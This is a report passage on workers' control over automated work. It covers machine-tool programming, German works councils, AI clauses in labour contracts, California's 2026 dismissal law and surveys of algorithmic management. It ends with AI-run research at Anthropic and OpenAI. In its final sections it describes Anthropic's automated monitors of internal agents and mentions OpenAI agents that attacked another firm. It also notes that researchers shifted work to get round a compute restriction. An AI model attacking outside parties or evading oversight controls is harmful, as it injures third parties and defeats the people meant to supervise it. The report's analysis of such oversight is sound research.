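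Unlike the small shops, the large aircraft company that OTA visited had unions, but its programmers still made many of the decisions that machinists had once made. Operators there kept control over cutting speed. A union may therefore make little difference to who programs if it bargains about other things. According to Noble, American unions mostly asked for notice, retraining, severance pay and better wages, and rarely challenged managers' right to choose the machines. But in Norway, the law required firms to involve unions when they introduced new technology. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* describes operators there who all trained as programmers.

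Britain and West Germany offer a more systematic comparison. In *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982) predicted that computer-controlled machine tools would support craft workers in Germany and benefit office staff in Britain. They expected this because German firms trained more of their workers through apprenticeships than British firms did and had foremen and managers with more technical knowledge, while British firms kept technical experts in separate departments.

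The case studies by Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner in *Computerised Machine Tools, Manpower Consequences and Skill Utilisation* (1983) largely supported this. They reported that German firms more often had shop-floor workers do the programming, while British firms tended to leave it to specialist planners. The size of the firm and the number of identical parts it made also mattered.

Differences between plants in the same country are a useful check because national tradition can't explain them. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley studied American plants of various sizes. She concluded that managers had not taken all the planning away from workers, but that there had been no general return to skilled work either. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she used a national survey from 1986 and 1987 of a random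 sample of plants in 21 industries. She examined whether technology and costs, promotion systems, relations with unions or the plant's organisation explained why some plants let manual workers program the machines and others didn't.

A random sample shows how common a practice is much better than a few visits do. But Kelley surveyed production managers, who may not know, or may not want to report, that operators quietly correct programs. The survey may therefore have recorded who was formally responsible for programming more accurately than who actually did it.

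### What the comparison held constant

These studies are good evidence that a machine doesn't determine how people work with it, but weaker evidence that capability doesn't matter, because the gap in capability between machine and operator wasn't held constant. The German firms had the same kind of machine as the British ones but more highly trained operators, so the gap was smaller. German operators may have programmed the machines because their institutions gave them more say, because they were better at it, or both.

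The two explanations are also connected. A country that trains many craftsmen makes it worthwhile for firms to let them program, and programming then keeps them skilled. A firm that moves programming to an office soon has operators who can't do it, and its managers can then truthfully say they had no choice. A cleaner test would take plants with equally skilled operators, let operators program in a randomly chosen half of the plants, and compare skill and output a few years later.

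Most of these firms were private companies, so ownership varied much less than training, law and bargaining did. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about whether a machine would affect workers differently if the workers or the state owned it.

### Works councils and AI

Germany gives employees an unusual amount of say over technology at work. Where staff have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's agreement, or an arbitration ruling, before introducing a system that can monitor how employees behave or perform. Since 2021 the employer has also had to tell the council about plans to use AI. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer normally pays. The expert helps council members oversee systems they can't evaluate themselves.

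However, the council's strongest right concerns monitoring, so it doesn't cover every way AI might affect people's skills. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg decided that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see what they typed, so it wasn't monitoring them. A council may therefore find it harder to block software that leaves doctors out of practice than software that times their work.

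The measured effects of such rights are modest. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a works council had somewhat less digital technology on average, but more of it where many jobs were physically demanding. This suggests that councils may welcome machines that make hard work easier rather than simply obstructing technology, though workplaces with councils differ from others in many ways. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on employee representation in Europe and found either no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms. Neither study measured how generative AI affects people's understanding or how often councils change the design of AI systems.

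### Contracts with writers, actors and journalists

Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material it gives them was AI-generated. AI output doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

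Video-game performers reached an agreement in 2025 after striking for nearly a year. Under it, a company needs a performer's consent to make a digital copy of her voice or movements, and she can suspend her consent to new material during a strike. Otherwise, a company could keep producing new dialogue with copies of striking performers.

It is hard to tell how much effect the writers' rules on AI have had, because all the major studios signed the same contract, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and employment in film and television also depends on how many programmes the studios order. A dispute at the news organisation Politico gives clearer evidence that such a contract can have some force. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its agreement with its journalists by introducing AI tools, including one that published live summaries of political events, without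 the required notice and bargaining. To win, the journalists had to find the AI's mistakes and know what the contract promised, but they didn't have to write faster than it did.

### California's law on dismissals

Most American employees have no union, so they can get any such right only through legislation. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system, but allows them to rely on one "primarily" if a person corroborates the result. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

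National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the reviewer must check the system's output against the data behind it or against other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on an automated system, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her.

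National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that examines time cards and reports that an employee is often absent, when her file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer can catch this by checking the file, which the machine didn't use, even if the machine is better at analysing time cards.

The California law also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the employer. An output that nobody can corroborate doesn't count, so the employee doesn't have to prove it wrong, whereas people had to disprove a machine's calculation under Australia's Robodebt scheme. But the reviewer usually works for the employer, and may corroborate a doubtful result because her manager wants the employee gone. The employer can also claim that it relied primarily on something else.

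Bargaining strength influenced the law as well as the contracts. California's main union federation sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to the California State Senate. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a version he considered too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law doesn't apply to parties with valid collective agreements, according to *SB 947* (2026) on the bill tracker GovBuddy, so the contract matters more for unionised staff.

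The law hasn't taken effect, so nobody can measure its results yet. The first National Law Review article says it will apply from 1 July 2027, while the second gives 1 January. After that, a national employer may well use the same software under different rules in California and neighbouring Nevada. Suppose the software flags 1,000 employees in each state, and the employer dismisses 900 of them in Nevada and 700 in California. If the two states' figures were similar before the law, the difference would suggest that reviewers were rejecting some of the software's results. Researchers would still have to find out whether the additional 200 employees who kept their jobs in California deserved to.

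From January 2027, a companion law will require Californian employers who announce mass layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation to state which tasks and jobs they are automating. The state will publish summaries.

### When nobody can judge the work

Machinists had an advantage that many people who supervise AI will lack. They could hear a tool straining, measure the finished part and compare it with the drawing. Managers had to listen to them because ignoring them led to scrapped parts. A mathematician who faces a million lines of machine-written proof, or an official who has to approve an AI's pension reform, may have no such way to tell good work from bad. In the earlier example of a boss and a subordinate, the boss's right to overrule lost about two-thirds of its value when a machine knew far more than she did. The right to change the program would help a reviewer little if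 she couldn't tell which changes would improve it.

However, workers have won some rights that they can exercise no matter how much better the machine is, including rights to refuse AI, to be paid and to set a system's aims. A screenwriter can refuse to use AI even if its dialogue is funnier than hers. A contract can guarantee her pay without anyone comparing the two scripts. A works council can insist that an employer never use a system to rank staff, without knowing how the system would rank them.

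People still need some knowledge to enforce these rules. A writer's right to know that a draft came from AI is worth little if the studio conceals it and she can't tell, and telling gets harder as AI writing improves. The works council has to find out whether managers are secretly ranking people. Detecting a forbidden ranking is usually easier than judging the machine's work, because an inspector can look for it in the company's records and emails. But the inspector needs access to those records, and the law or the contract has to guarantee that too.

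Winning such rights may also take more bargaining power than exercising them. The writers' strike worked because studios needed scripts and couldn't get good enough ones elsewhere. If AI could supply nine-tenths of what a studio needs, a strike would cost it roughly a tenth as much, and the writers might get a much worse contract. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general will lose bargaining power in this way. A union contract comes up for renewal every few years, whereas a statute stays in force until legislators change it. People who expect to become less needed therefore have a good reason to seek legal rights early, although those rights will still depend on a government willing to enforce them.

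## Surveys and company figures on who does the thinking

Laws and contracts may give people the right to question software at work, but they don't show how common such software is or whether people feel able to question it. Surveys can help answer both questions, because people can usually say how often they use AI, whether it worries them and whether they think they could refuse it. They are much less reliable at judging their own skill, because noticing a mistake often takes the same skill as avoiding it.

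### Worry, effort and confidence

Scientific American reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey from June 2026 worried about losing some of their skills through over-reliance on AI. The article doesn't give the sample size or the question's wording, and a question that mentions over-reliance may encourage worried answers. Measured results are more mixed, since the Polish colonoscopy study found a loss of skill and the later Norwegian one found no clear loss. The worry could still be useful, because people who fear losing a skill may agree to practise it.

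Lee and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These correlations don't show that trusting AI makes people think less. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email has good reason to trust it and little to think about. People who think highly of their own abilities may also overrate their critical thinking.

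In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) object that such studies capture only a moment. They followed an AI system for planning radiotherapy through its first year at five hospital sites. Forty-two people, mostly doctors, physicists and treatment planners, took part in interviews, workshops and sessions where they thought aloud as they worked. At first, planning became 15% faster and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, some were saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted approving plans too quickly.

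A survey in the first few weeks would therefore have made the system look like a success. The specialist's admission is better evidence than the remark about intuition, because people can observe how long they spend on a plan, and the hospital could check that time against the software's records. To find out whether anyone's judgement had worsened, the hospital would have to ask staff to plan some treatments without AI and have colleagues grade the plans.

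A small German study did grade people's answers. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned students and staff at one institute of technology three times over six months. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but this may partly reflect who answered, since some people dropped out and others joined.

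Participants also tried four mathematics problems and could use ChatGPT if they wanted. About 95% solved the easiest, a simple percentage, but only 48% solved the hardest, which asked for the best plan under several constraints. About 82% thought they had solved the hardest problem correctly, 34.6 percentage points more than actually had.

That gap is probably overstated, because only ChatGPT users reported how confident they were. The percentages fit 14 confident people among 17 users, but 11 correct answers among all 23 participants. If the other six all got the problem wrong, 65% of the users were right, and the gap halves. The scores also measure people and ChatGPT together, like the practice grades in the Turkish school experiment, so they don't show what anyone could do alone.

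### Software that manages staff

Surveys are more useful for finding out how much software makes decisions about workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, which is software that does all or part of a manager's job. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States work for firms that use at least one such tool. The figure averages 79% across the four European countries and is 40% in Japan.

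| Share of managers whose firms have software that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs staff, for example by assigning shifts or tasks | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors staff, for example their speed or location | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates staff, for example by setting targets | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The totals are high partly because the definition is broad enough to count a firm with one program that records working hours, with or without AI. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports that a study for the European Commission found that only a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. That is closer to what most people would mean by a machine in charge. Firms are also more cautious where the consequences are serious. Across the OECD's six countries,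 23% of firms have software that rewards good performance and 14% have software that penalises poor performance.

Among managers who use these tools, 27% said that being unable to follow the software's logic was a problem in their workplace, and 28% said it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision. Some of the other 73% may also be unable to explain what the software does, because a manager who approves every schedule without asking how the program made it may never discover that she can't explain it. The OECD's summary gives no figure for how often managers overrule the software, which would be better evidence of real authority. Researchers could ask each manager what she did the last time she disagreed with the program, then compare the answers with the program's records.

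Sixty per cent of managers said the tools improve their decisions, and they credited this partly to having more autonomy. This counts somewhat against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory that local managers will lose discretion, but a mid-level manager may gain power while her staff lose it. She may also be wrong that she decides better, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's estimates. Managers don't seem to think their jobs need less skill, since 60% reported a greater need for analytical skills and only 3% a smaller one.

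The OECD didn't survey the workers whom the software manages. TUAC (2025), which represents trade unions at the OECD, considers these workers' protections inadequate and points out that 55% of American firms in the survey monitor workers' conversations. Desmarais reports that European unions are struggling to negotiate over such systems. But managers at almost two-thirds of firms say their firm consults workers or their representatives. Both sides could be right, because a firm can consult its staff without changing its plans.

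### What it means for Claude to lead

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no person involved). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above, but Claude was not working fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

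The 26% therefore describes who carries out the work, and people may still choose its aims. The sudden rise may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. Suppose a quarter of the tasks each needed five human corrections last year, two in February and one in August. If a task counts as led by AI only when it needs no more than one correction, the index would still be zero in February and would reach 25% in August, although most of the improvement came before February.

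Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that misses where a person stepped in to fix Claude's work would give Claude too much credit. Anthropic's interests could also bias the figure up or down, since a high number may please investors but worry regulators.

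Anthropic's figures on supervision are more relevant to control. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automatic system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two records in a thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. A person therefore sees about one record in every one to two million through this process. Researchers also look at their own agents' output, but the company relies on machines to decide what most needs a person's attention.

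### An outside look at Anthropic

With Anthropic's help, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

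The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others go faster.

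METR's estimate supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because a laboratory could double its pace with AI that works only under close direction. Outsiders could test the 26% by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may make such a test possible.

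### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so this claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, which it calls preliminary. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result.

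The definition is fairly modest and compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents did poorly at open-ended research. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. It also says that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decision about what to study next may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

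Some of OpenAI's figures are relevant to shared understanding. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions where colleagues could bring their problems. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, and that may well be right, but Acemoglu and colleagues treat a similar decline on Stack Overflow as a warning.

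OpenAI's leaders could still stop the work. They paused part of the company's training for two weeks after its agents attacked another firm in July, and in August they restricted Astra, the company's most capable model, to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%. But researchers moved enough work to other models to replace about 85% of the drop, so the restriction barely reduced the total amount of training.

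### Feeling faster and being faster

People often misjudge how much AI helps them, even at work they know well. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and the trial has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers in a later study held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the later study likely understates AI's benefit.

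Self-reported gains from AI have become very large. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

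The employees' figure of 12 and METR's estimate of 1.9 don't directly contradict each other. The employees compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier pace, when staff already had some AI. Faster people also don't speed up every part of the work. If AI makes half of a team's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. But some of the difference may be exaggeration, as it was among the programmers.

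These impressions matter more when a company uses them to judge whether a model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would automate the company's research. According to METR (2026), the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR also noted that research could speed up substantially long before AI automated all of it.

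Unlike the overconfident programmers, Anthropic seems to have erred on the low side in its next report, in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version with the company's private data and found that it "overall understates" how much research was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
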